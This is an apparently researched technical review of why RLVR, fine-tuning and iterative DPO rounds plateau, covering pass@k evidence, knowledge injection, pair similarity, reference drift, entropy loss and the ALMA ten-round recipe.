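*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the problems. These scores do not separate the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, so they are not evidence that a judge's feedback alone was enough.

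Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which judges answers with automatic checks, contributes to such progress. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared trained models with the models they started from. They measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

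With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the starting models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the starting models overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics test, for example, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts per problem. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256). Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results.

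Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find correct answers more efficiently but does not give it new ways of reasoning. On AIME 2024, the starting model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. It also gave a high probability to the trained model's answers, although the team checked this on only two problems. In contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's worked solutions did better than its starting model at every k.

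ProRL, a 2025 project by Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and colleagues, challenged this conclusion by running reinforcement learning for much longer. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares the resulting model with its starting model on graph-colouring puzzles, in which connected points must have different colours. On puzzles with 15 points, the starting model solved 10% in one attempt and all of them within 512 attempts, while ProRL solved all of them in one. On puzzles with 20 points, the starting model solved none in one or two attempts, while ProRL solved 88.1% in one. The 15-point result fits the view that training mostly makes existing answers more likely, but the 20-point result is harder to explain that way.

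Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, an old puzzle game, into a new programming language and wrote new puzzles for it, so no model could have seen the solutions in pretraining. On one family of puzzles, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none, even with 128 attempts at each puzzle. Ordinary RLVR made no progress because every answer earned a reward of zero.

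The team then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This alone almost never produced a complete solution, but it served as a warm-up. When they switched back to pass-or-fail rewards, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed for about 450 updates, then it suddenly began to succeed. It eventually solved all 100 test puzzles. No one had shown it a correct solution, so scores alone can sometimes lead a model to a method it had almost never used.

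In related experiments with a bouncing-ball simulation, the skills models learned carried over to harder versions and some new combinations, but much less to problems that needed a different kind of solution.

New methods can also come from improving simpler steps. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a five-step problem in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*. If a model gets each step right 30% of the time, and the steps are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). Raising the accuracy of each step to 70% increases this to 17%. With eight samples per problem, the chance of at least one correct answer would rise from 2% to 77%.

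To test this idea, the team invented four algebra-like systems and trained models only on single operations. The models improved on problems with two to five operations, which they had never practised. Accuracy on each step largely predicted accuracy on the whole problem, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. Training also made the models worse at some tasks, because it maximised average reward rather than success on each problem.

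A model must first learn the individual skills that a task combines. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that after a model had learned the component skills, it needed only 50 examples of the combined task to improve significantly. Training on the combined task helps when a model knows every step but cannot yet combine them, but not when a step requires a fact that the model has never stored.

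Studies also disagree about when new skills appear. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that in a trillion-parameter model, pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the opposite order, in which early training may narrow the range of problems a model can solve and longer training widens it. The order may depend on the starting model and the training method, so neither pattern reliably shows when to stop training.

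### What pass@k can and cannot prove

Pass@k depends on both the average success rate and how success is spread across problems. Suppose one model solves every problem half the time, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. At k = 8, the first reaches 99.6% and the second stays at 50%. Training that makes a model more consistent can therefore lower pass@k while raising pass@1.

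A model's pass@k can fall even when it learns to solve new problems. If training makes 6 problems solvable and 10 others unsolvable, the number it can solve falls by 4. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found this pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. During training, the model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others. After training only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, the model had a higher pass@256 on difficult tests than it had at the start.

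Zero successes do not prove that a model lacks an ability. By a common statistical rule, 128 failures in a row show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/128, or 2.3%. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving the five-step problem would fail all 128 attempts nearly three-quarters of the time.

This also complicates the Manufactoria result. Each update used 768 answers, so 450 updates produced about 346,000. If one answer in 100,000 were correct, the run would produce about three correct answers, but a test with 128 attempts per puzzle would probably yield none. Training may therefore have started from a few rare successes. Partial credit still mattered, because pass-or-fail training from the original model had stalled.

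High scores at large k can also come from guessing. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) warns that this is a particular problem when there are few possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 attempts 23% of the time, and within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind some correct answers to very hard problems. The starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems from GSM8K and, after they excluded an unclear case, to 5 of 6 from AIME 2024. Guessing is a much smaller concern in programming, where a solution has to pass a set of tests.

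*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the change in pass@256 together with pass@1. If both rise and guessing has been ruled out, that is good evidence that training has enabled the model to solve more problems within 256 attempts. It doesn't show whether the ability is entirely new or was previously too rare to detect.

### Teaching new facts by fine-tuning

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that training a model on the correct answer, the obvious remedy for a missing fact, can damage its other knowledge. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S the same factual questions many times and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

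The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned more of them, it made more mistakes on test questions about other facts. The following formula fitted the results well:

test accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U,

where K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the total number of training examples, and U is the same for unknown examples. If half the examples are known and half unknown, learning only the known half gives an accuracy of about 40.6%. Learning the rest as well lowers it to 36.4%.

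After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of questions about facts it had previously always got right, compared with 95.6% when training stopped at its best point. The most useful training examples overall were facts that the model recalled only some of the time, which suggests that fine-tuning is better at making existing knowledge reliable than at adding new knowledge.

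Newer work shows that much of this damage is avoidable. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other facts it had known before training.

| Training | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
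| Updating only the attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Training on known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Standard fine-tuning plus a penalty for changed outputs | About 93–95% | 91% |

The penalty in the last row keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself, much like the KL penalty in preference training. It reduced the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2 and had little effect on learning new ones. On ordinary instruction data, it also preserved factual accuracy and slightly improved the AlpacaEval score.

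The damage seems to come mainly from similar facts interfering with one another. After learning that Bergadena, an invented place, was in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When random identifiers replaced the names, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts.

Fine-tuning can therefore add facts, but only if the training text contains them. In best-of-n fine-tuning and DPO on the policy's own answers, the text contains a correct fact only if the policy happens to write it. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may also apply to DPO on answers from other sources, but they did not test this.

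### Bringing in knowledge from outside

Worked solutions from a stronger model can supply methods as well as facts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a few of them to give reinforcement learning a starting point. In each of three rounds, they gave the model 256 attempts at each problem to find the ones it could barely solve or couldn't solve. They trained it on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then ran ordinary GRPO on a wider set.

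Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The size of the gain is uncertain. One starting model, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, scored 0% on AIME 2024 with one attempt, which is implausibly low for a reasoning model. The test may have cut its answers short or misread their format. For another model, the paper lists 86 unsolved problems, but its percentages imply only about 53.

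If the missing knowledge is in documents, developers can continue pretraining the model on them. A few documents rarely provide enough text, so *SPA* (2026) first uses a language model to expand them into a much larger synthetic collection, then trains on that. The aim is for the model to answer questions about the material without access to the original documents. This method suits a field with its own literature better than it suits the occasional corrections that come up in a round of feedback.

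Training on questions and answers alone may not be enough to fill gaps in a model's knowledge. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites earlier work in which models learned little about recent news this way. It also cites evidence that fine-tuning works well when combined with retrieval.

Retrieval finds documents relevant to a user's question and adds them to the prompt. This gives the model access to new information without storing it in the model's parameters, as *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) explains. Retrieval can immediately supply the density of seawater, for example, but the model still needs a method for using it. *Feedback Friction* also shows that models do not always use correct information in their prompts.

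Developers can also give the judge retrieved documents, which could help it catch factual errors it would otherwise miss. Correct reference answers similarly helped the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested.

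## What else stops the gains, and what has made them last longer?

Even with an accurate judge and enough knowledge, a model can stop improving because of how developers run the rounds. The two answers in each pair may become too similar, the model may drift too far from its starting point, its answers may lose variety, or the prompts may become too easy to teach it anything. Researchers have tried remedies for all of these problems, and most raised scores, but few experiments ran long enough to show that the remedies postpone the plateau.

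### When chosen and rejected answers grow alike

DPO learns from the contrast between two answers, and its gradient, which determines how training changes the model's parameters, depends on that contrast. For one pair, the gradient is

∇loss = −β × (1 − σ(m)) × (∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)),

where m is β times the gap between the two log-ratios, and ∇log π of an answer is the direction in which that answer's probability rises fastest. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so it makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

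The factor 1 − σ(m) is the pair's weight. If developers use the latest policy as the reference, the weight starts every round at 0.5, so it can't explain why later rounds achieve less. The difference in the last pair of brackets can explain it, because when two answers are nearly the same, the changes that would make each of them more likely are also nearly the same and mostly cancel.

Suppose, as a very simple model, that an answer's probability depends on two features, correctness and clarity, each multiplied by a trainable number. The difference in brackets is then the chosen answer's features minus the rejected answer's. In an early round, the chosen explanation of why ice floats might have features (0.9, 0.8) and the rejected one (0.2, 0.4), a difference of (0.7, 0.4). In a later round, the rejected answer might be a slightly clumsier version of the chosen one, with features (0.85, 0.75).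 The difference is now (0.05, 0.05), and the gradient is about 11 times smaller.

Wang, Wang and colleagues looked for this effect in Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025). They trained Llama-3.1-8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers in each round's pairs. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank by a factor of nine, and the model's internal representations of the two answers became more similar.

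Their theorem bounds the size of the difference in brackets by C × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖, where h is the vector that represents an answer inside the model. It assumes that the gradient changes smoothly with this vector and that texts and vectors correspond one to one. The second assumption is an idealisation, because real texts are separate sequences of words, not points in a continuous space. C can also differ from pair to pair, and the gradient is sure to vanish as the answers converge only if C stays below some fixed limit.

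A smaller gradient does not necessarily mean smaller steps, either. Developers usually train language models with the Adam optimiser or a variant, which divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. If all the gradients shrink together, the steps stay about the same size, but random label errors make up more of each step.

### Taking rejected answers from an earlier model

To keep the chosen and rejected answers apart, Wang and colleagues changed where both come from. In each round, the current model and the first fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all 14. The current model's highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of all 14 becomes the rejected one.

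The team trains a temporary successor on these pairs and has it write seven more answers. If the best of these scores higher than the chosen answer, it replaces that answer. The team then discards the successor and trains the current model on the improved pairs. Because each round involves two training runs, the team compares two rounds of this method with four rounds of ordinary self-rewarding.

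The full method won 29.44% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, while ordinary self-rewarding won 19.69%. The table gives length-corrected scores, which started at 8.73.

| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 13.29 | 17.00 | 17.54 | 19.92 |
| Rejected answers from the first or current model | 14.35 | 20.96 | 24.75 | 25.73 |
| The same, with chosen answers from the successor | 20.48 | 27.94 | – | – |

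Most of the improvement came from changing the rejected answers. That change alone brought the model's uncorrected win rate to 29.06%, almost the same as with the full method.

These results are stronger evidence that the remedy works than that the collapse of the score gap is what stops the gains. Ordinary self-rewarding was still gaining in its fourth round, after the gap had collapsed. And even with the first model still supplying the rejected answers, the gains shrank from 6.61 points in the second round to 3.79 in the third and 0.98 in the fourth.

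The advantage also varied between models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the full method had an uncorrected win rate of 35.90%, compared with 18.14% for ordinary self-rewarding. With Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 33.66% and 32.91%, a difference well within sampling error.

### How much does the gap matter?

Two studies of single training runs reach different conclusions about the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 21 sets of pairs. Each set took its chosen answers from one Qwen 2.5 model and its rejected answers from a smaller one. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5. Performance rose with the average gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

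A toy experiment in the same paper shows that a small difference between paired answers can greatly change what a model writes. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it wrote 81.1. When both answers had three, it wrote 6.1. The model learned from the three-versus-two pairs to write more headings, even though both answers had fewer than it usually wrote.

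A gap between the chosen and rejected answers does not always help. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one, training on those pairs made their model worse. They suspect that training made both answers less likely, which does harm when even the rejected answer is much better than anything the model normally writes.

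*What Matters in Data for DPO?* argues that the quality of the chosen answers matters more than the gap in quality between chosen and rejected answers. Widening the gap by replacing the rejected answers, while keeping the chosen ones the same, added 0.8 to 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0. Better chosen answers added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant.

The two results are compatible if all the gaps in the second study were already large enough. Its theoretical analysis also implies that some contrast is necessary. If training could minimise the DPO loss perfectly, the result would be

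π(y | x) ∝ (share of y among chosen answers / share of y among rejected answers)^(1/β) × π₀(y | x).

With β = 0.1, an answer that is 20% more common among the chosen answers than among the rejected ones becomes about six times as likely relative to an answer equally common in both groups. If it is only 2% more common, it becomes about 1.2 times as likely, and if the shares are equal, nothing changes. Real training stops well short of the ideal this formula describes, but a small gap can still teach the model something.

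*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) points out that an average gap can also hide large differences between individual pairs. Developers could discard the pairs whose answers are closest, but they would then have fewer pairs to train on.

Using rejected answers from the first model carries risks. According to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), an unlikely rejected answer can dominate the update, because the slope of log p is 1/p, which is 2 at a probability of 0.5 and 100 at 0.01. Training can also lower the probabilities of both answers in a pair and shift probability to answers outside it. Pairs that use the first model's answers may be especially prone to this, because the current policy may rarely produce those answers.

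Training may also reinforce differences between the chosen and rejected answers that aren't improvements. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models traits such as superstitious optimism, then ran DPO in rounds without a judge. They always used the latest model's answer as the chosen one and the first model's as the rejected one. The traits grew stronger over the rounds, in some runs to an extreme, because pairs of this kind reward any change from the first model.

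A judge should prevent this, but only if it isn't biased towards the change. When Wang and colleagues used an outside 13-billion-parameter judge, the full method's win rate before correcting for length rose from 31.30% to 35.40% in the second round. But its length-corrected score fell from 26.61 to 19.87, which suggests that much of the apparent gain came from longer answers.

### Drift from the starting model

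When each round's policy serves as the next round's reference, a mistake learned in one round becomes part of the standard for the next.

In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) tried to prevent this by building the reference model from several earlier models. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on 12,000 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They labelled the new pairs with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and deliberately reversed 10% of the labels.

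With plain iterative DPO, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4.1-nano fell from 28.7% in the second round to 23.4% in the third. With a merged reference, it reached 38.8% in the third round.

Merging combines models by averaging their parameters:

merged parameters = α₀ × θ₀ + α₁ × θ₁ + … + α_T × θ_T,

where θ_t contains the parameters of the model after round t, and the weights α_t add up to one. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, for example, a parameter that was 1.0, 1.2 and 1.6 in three successive models becomes 1.36. Fu and Xue kept the old models fixed and trained only the weights, so that the merged model would favour chosen answers over rejected ones. They also rewarded evenly spread weights, because otherwise nearly all the weight went to one model. A simple average with equal weights reached 31.6%.

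Further runs with different shares of reversed labels show how much of the decline was due to wrong labels. The table gives win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model, as judged by GPT-4.1-nano.

| Labels reversed | Plain iterative DPO, rounds 1–3 | Merged reference, rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2, 62.0, 63.9 | 58.2, 66.1, 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8, 61.5, 59.7 | 56.8, 62.9, 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0, 55.4, 53.2 | 53.0, 57.4, 58.9 |
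| 50% | 50.6, 50.1, 49.0 | 50.6, 51.3, 50.1 |

Plain iterative DPO kept improving for all three rounds when the labels were correct, and declined only when some were wrong. Updating the reference was therefore not enough by itself to cause a decline in this experiment. The drift explanation also depends on the judge's accuracy, because a more accurate judge would leave fewer errors to carry over.

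The fall from 61.5 to 59.7 is also small. If both figures come from the 1,000 main test prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points. The length-corrected score fell by more, about 2.7 standard errors under the same assumption.

Merging helped even when every label was correct, so it must do more than limit the damage from wrong labels. Averaging may combine the strengths of different models, and training the merging weights makes extra use of the preference data. But the comparison lacks a run that keeps the fine-tuned model as the reference throughout, as Dong and colleagues did, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from merging and how much from having an older reference.

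Restarting every round from the first model is a more drastic way to limit drift, and it gave the best results in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. Roe and colleagues isolated the effect of restarting and found that traits mostly did not grow, whereas they kept strengthening, often to an extreme, when each round continued from the previous checkpoint. The one exception was restarting with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, where growth stopped only after the second round.

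The same experiment suggests that if restarting stops unwanted habits from building up, it may also stop good ones from building up, unless the model can relearn them from the training data. Developers who restart therefore need to keep the data from earlier rounds or make sure that the newest answers already reflect what the model has learned.

Drift can also show up in the text before the main score falls. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) describes up to six rounds of DPO, each starting from the last, for a model that turns another model's internal activity into text. Gains were large in the first few rounds and small in later ones, while repetition within the outputs kept growing. The researchers therefore chose a checkpoint by its validation score instead of using the last one. In the runs by Roe and colleagues, sentences were much shorter by the fourth round, although GPT-4o-mini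 still rated the answers as fairly coherent.

### When answers lose variety

Researchers usually measure the variety of a policy's output by its entropy,

H = −Σ p × log p,

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens and p is each token's probability. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17.

Reinforcement learning tends to lower a policy's entropy because it makes successful answers more likely. The policy then tries fewer alternatives, finds fewer improvements, and concentrates further on what it already does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring.

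The effect on learning is easiest to see when a policy has only two possible answers to a prompt, with rewards of 1 and 0. If the more likely answer has probability p, the gradient of the average reward with respect to the difference between their logits has size p × (1 − p).

| Probability of the favourite | Entropy | Gradient size | Chance that 8 samples include both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
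| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.09 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.01 | 8% |

These numbers are the same whether the favourite is right or wrong. If it is right, little remains to learn from the prompt, but if it is wrong, the policy rarely tries the better answer and can hardly correct itself. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a more general result that the policy's entropy limits the size of the gradient. DPO has a similar problem when the chosen and rejected answers converge.

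*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports an earlier finding that reward and entropy often follow a simple curve:

reward = b − a × exp(H),

where a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. With the invented values a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, the reward is 0.36 at an entropy of 1, 0.57 at 0.5 and 0.68 at 0.1. It can never exceed 0.70, the value at zero entropy. On this curve, a policy pays for each improvement with some of its variety, and the same loss of entropy brings smaller gains as training continues.

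### Can developers prevent the loss?

In an experiment from *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), GRPO lost most of its entropy by about step 175, and its test score levelled off around then. With a standard bonus for high entropy, entropy began to fluctuate wildly and the score still levelled off. The paper's method, AEnt, kept entropy stable, and the score continued to rise.

The timing alone would prove little, since a policy would also become more certain once it had learned most of what it could from its training problems. The run with AEnt is better evidence because AEnt kept entropy stable and the gains continued.

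Other studies support the general idea. According to *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO tends to lose entropy, while two related algorithms, DAPO and GSPO, partly preserve it. Explicitly controlling entropy improved on GRPO and DAPO in competition mathematics and on AppWorld, a test in which agents use simulated apps, and also helped models learn tasks one after another. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) presents Entrocraft, which lets developers choose how entropy should change during training. It steers entropy by rejecting some sampled answers, which shifts the balance between above-average and below-average ones. The paper claims continued improvement on more data "without saturation", though a finite run cannot rule out a later plateau.

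However, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that performance can keep improving without a loss of entropy, which conflicts with the idea that a policy must always give up variety to improve. The correlation between entropy and performance also depended heavily on the task. The study traced most of the entropy loss to tokens in better-than-average answers, and reduced it by changing how much those tokens count in training.

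These experiments used reinforcement learning, mostly with automatic checks, so their results may not carry over to a few rounds of DPO on chat prompts. Wu and colleagues did find that answers became less varied over rounds of imitation and DPO. But Roe and colleagues measured how widely their models spread probability over possible continuations. The spread at first increased as traits grew stronger and dropped only in runs where the text became incoherent, so a model can evidently drift a long way before it loses variety.

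Taking more samples per prompt can partly compensate for low variety. If the most likely answer has a probability of 99%, eight samples include another answer 8% of the time, while 200 samples do so 87% of the time. *BroRL* (2025) gives another reason for taking more samples. An update based on a few answers also changes the probabilities of unsampled answers, which can lower the total probability of correct ones. In the paper's simulation, enough samples removed these losses.

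### New prompts and harder prompts

Prompts can stop yielding usable training pairs even if the policy's answers remain varied. Suppose the judge marks answers as right or wrong, and the policy writes eight answers to each prompt. If it gets a prompt right 70% of the time, the eight answers include both a right and a wrong one, which makes a usable pair, 94% of the time. Once it gets the prompt right 99% of the time, that falls to 8%. Pang and colleagues ran into this shortage on ARC-Challenge.

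Unused prompts help if the policy had learned particular answers to the old ones. They help much less if the policy can already handle all prompts of that kind, and then it needs harder ones. But prompts it almost never gets right are as unproductive as easy ones, so the difficulty has to rise with the policy's ability.

One approach is to train on existing questions in a better order. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes training that starts with questions to which the model's answers agree in meaning and moves on to those where they differ more, so that the policy is better prepared for the harder questions. But reordering doesn't add harder questions, so a strong enough policy will still run out of questions to learn from.

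The alternative is to write new prompts during training, as in J-Zero, where the task-writing model adapts as the solver improves. This can keep the supply of useful tasks going for longer, but the judge then has to assess harder questions, where it is usually least reliable. Harder prompts could therefore give the solver more mistakes to learn from but leave it with too few correct judgments.

### Ten rounds with ALMA

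ALMA, a recipe from Yasunaga and colleagues, combines several of these remedies in an unusually long run. It starts from the pretrained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and uses only 9,000 human-labelled examples: 5,000 answers to imitate and 4,000 scores for training the judge.

The team first created prompts by showing the pretrained model three to five examples at a time and having it write another, which eventually produced 100 million different prompts. Many were ordinary requests, such as planning a trip, so the team sorted all the prompts into a million groups by similarity. For each round, it picked 50,000 groups and took one unused prompt from each, which gave rare and complex requests a better chance of being selected.

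The team then trained two fine-tuned models on the same 5,000 examples with different random seeds. From the second feedback round on, these two and the latest model each supplied a third of the 200 answers per prompt, and the judge picked the best one. The team then trained the original pretrained model on the winning answers from all rounds so far, together with the 5,000 human-selected examples. By the end, this set contained about 505,000 examples. The whole process took about five days on 512 H100 processors.

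The judge had improved considerably before the rounds began. The pretrained model, given only a few examples, had an accuracy of 0.492 on RewardBench. Fine-tuning raised this to 0.669, averaging over the possible scores raised it to 0.846, and further training on 20,000 of the judge's own judgments raised it to 0.863. The judge was still weak on the benchmark's difficult chat comparisons, with an accuracy of 0.537.

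The team measured progress with Armo, a separate reward model, on five sets of chat prompts. The table counts only the rounds of feedback, while the paper counts the initial fine-tuning as round one, so the final model is round eleven in the paper.

| Feedback rounds completed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n fine-tuning | 7.78 | 7.89 | 7.99 | 8.07 | 8.15 | 8.20 | 8.34 |
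| DPO | 7.78 | 7.99 | 8.03 | 8.07 | 8.12 | 8.16 | – |

The final model came close to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which scored 8.41. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the two were nearly equal, at 22.8% and 22.9%. When GPT-4o did the scoring instead of Armo, the ten rounds raised the average from 7.94 to 8.22, half the improvement measured with Armo. The team had used Armo to make its design choices, so the recipe may suit Armo's scoring particularly well.

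The gains lasted longer than usual but still shrank. The first five rounds of best-of-n fine-tuning added 0.42 points and the next five added 0.14. Yasunaga and colleagues report that the benefit of further rounds begins to slow after ten, based on comparing ways to divide a fixed computing budget between rounds and samples per prompt. Two other divisions scored 8.17 and 8.13. Because more rounds leave fewer samples for each prompt, the comparison doesn't show what would happen if developers added rounds without reducing the samples.

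The scores also closely follow the amount of training data. The set of winning answers grew from 50,000 after the first round to 500,000 after the tenth. If each doubling of the data adds the same amount, the first and last scores imply a gain of about 0.14 points per doubling. This predicts 8.03, 8.10, 8.16 and 8.20 after rounds two to five, and the actual scores were 7.99, 8.07, 8.15 and 8.20. If this pattern continued, the next 0.14 points would take another ten rounds. The growing dataset may therefore have contributed as much to the improvement as the repeated feedback did. Training once on 500,000 answers from the two initial models would help separate these effects.

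How long the gains last also depends on the starting model. ALMA began with a lightly fine-tuned model that had a lot of room to improve, and it ended up performing about as well as Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which SPPO could still improve considerably. ALMA's long run therefore ended below the level where other methods had stopped improving.

### What ALMA's comparisons isolate

The recipe changed the prompts, the sampling, the judge and the training together. Some of the paper's comparisons vary one part at a time:

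| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts from different groups instead of random ones | 7.79 → 7.89 on the five prompt sets |
| Answers from three models instead of only the latest | 7.53 → 7.55 on MT-Bench |
| Fine-tuned judge with averaged scores and further training | 0.492 → 0.863 on RewardBench |
| More samples per prompt | The selected answers kept improving beyond 200 samples |

None of these comparisons follows a policy for ten rounds, so they show that a change improved the result at one point, not that it made the gains last. The team also credits using new prompts in every round and restarting from the pretrained model with preventing a plateau, but reports no comparison that removes either one. The judge improved a lot, but the paper doesn't show how a policy trained with the weaker judge would have performed.

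According to Yasunaga and colleagues, sampling only from the latest model reinforces hallucinations, or invented facts, especially in science and technology. This claim rests on a very small difference. Sampling only from the latest model scored 8.26 on MT-Bench's science questions, while sampling from all three models scored 8.32. The category has only ten questions, so the gap is 0.6 points in total, less than a single point on one question. The score also measures overall quality, not the number of false statements. The older models may well help to preserve accurate answers, but this result is too small to establish it.

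### How to recognise each cause

Each cause has a measurable sign that developers can look for before they choose a remedy. Several signs can appear together. For example, a policy that has drifted may also give more uniform answers.

| Cause | Sign in a run | Remedy | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected answers grow alike | An independent judge gives the two answers in each pair increasingly similar scores | Take rejected answers from an earlier model; improve the chosen answers | Moderate that the remedy raises scores; weak that the shrinking gap causes the plateau |
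| The policy drifts and carries errors forward | Divergence from the first model grows while independent scores fall; text becomes longer, choppier or more repetitive | Merge earlier models into the reference; restart from the first model | Moderate, but in the clearest test the decline appeared only with wrong labels |
| Answers lose variety | Entropy falls towards zero; repeated samples give nearly the same answer | Control entropy; raise the sampling temperature; sample more answers or use several models | Moderate for reinforcement learning; weak for rounds of DPO |
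| Prompts become too familiar or too easy | Fewer prompts yield usable pairs; the policy gives less varied answers to old prompts than to new ones | Use new prompts; raise their difficulty as the policy improves | Good that usable pairs can run out; weak that new prompts alone extend the gains |
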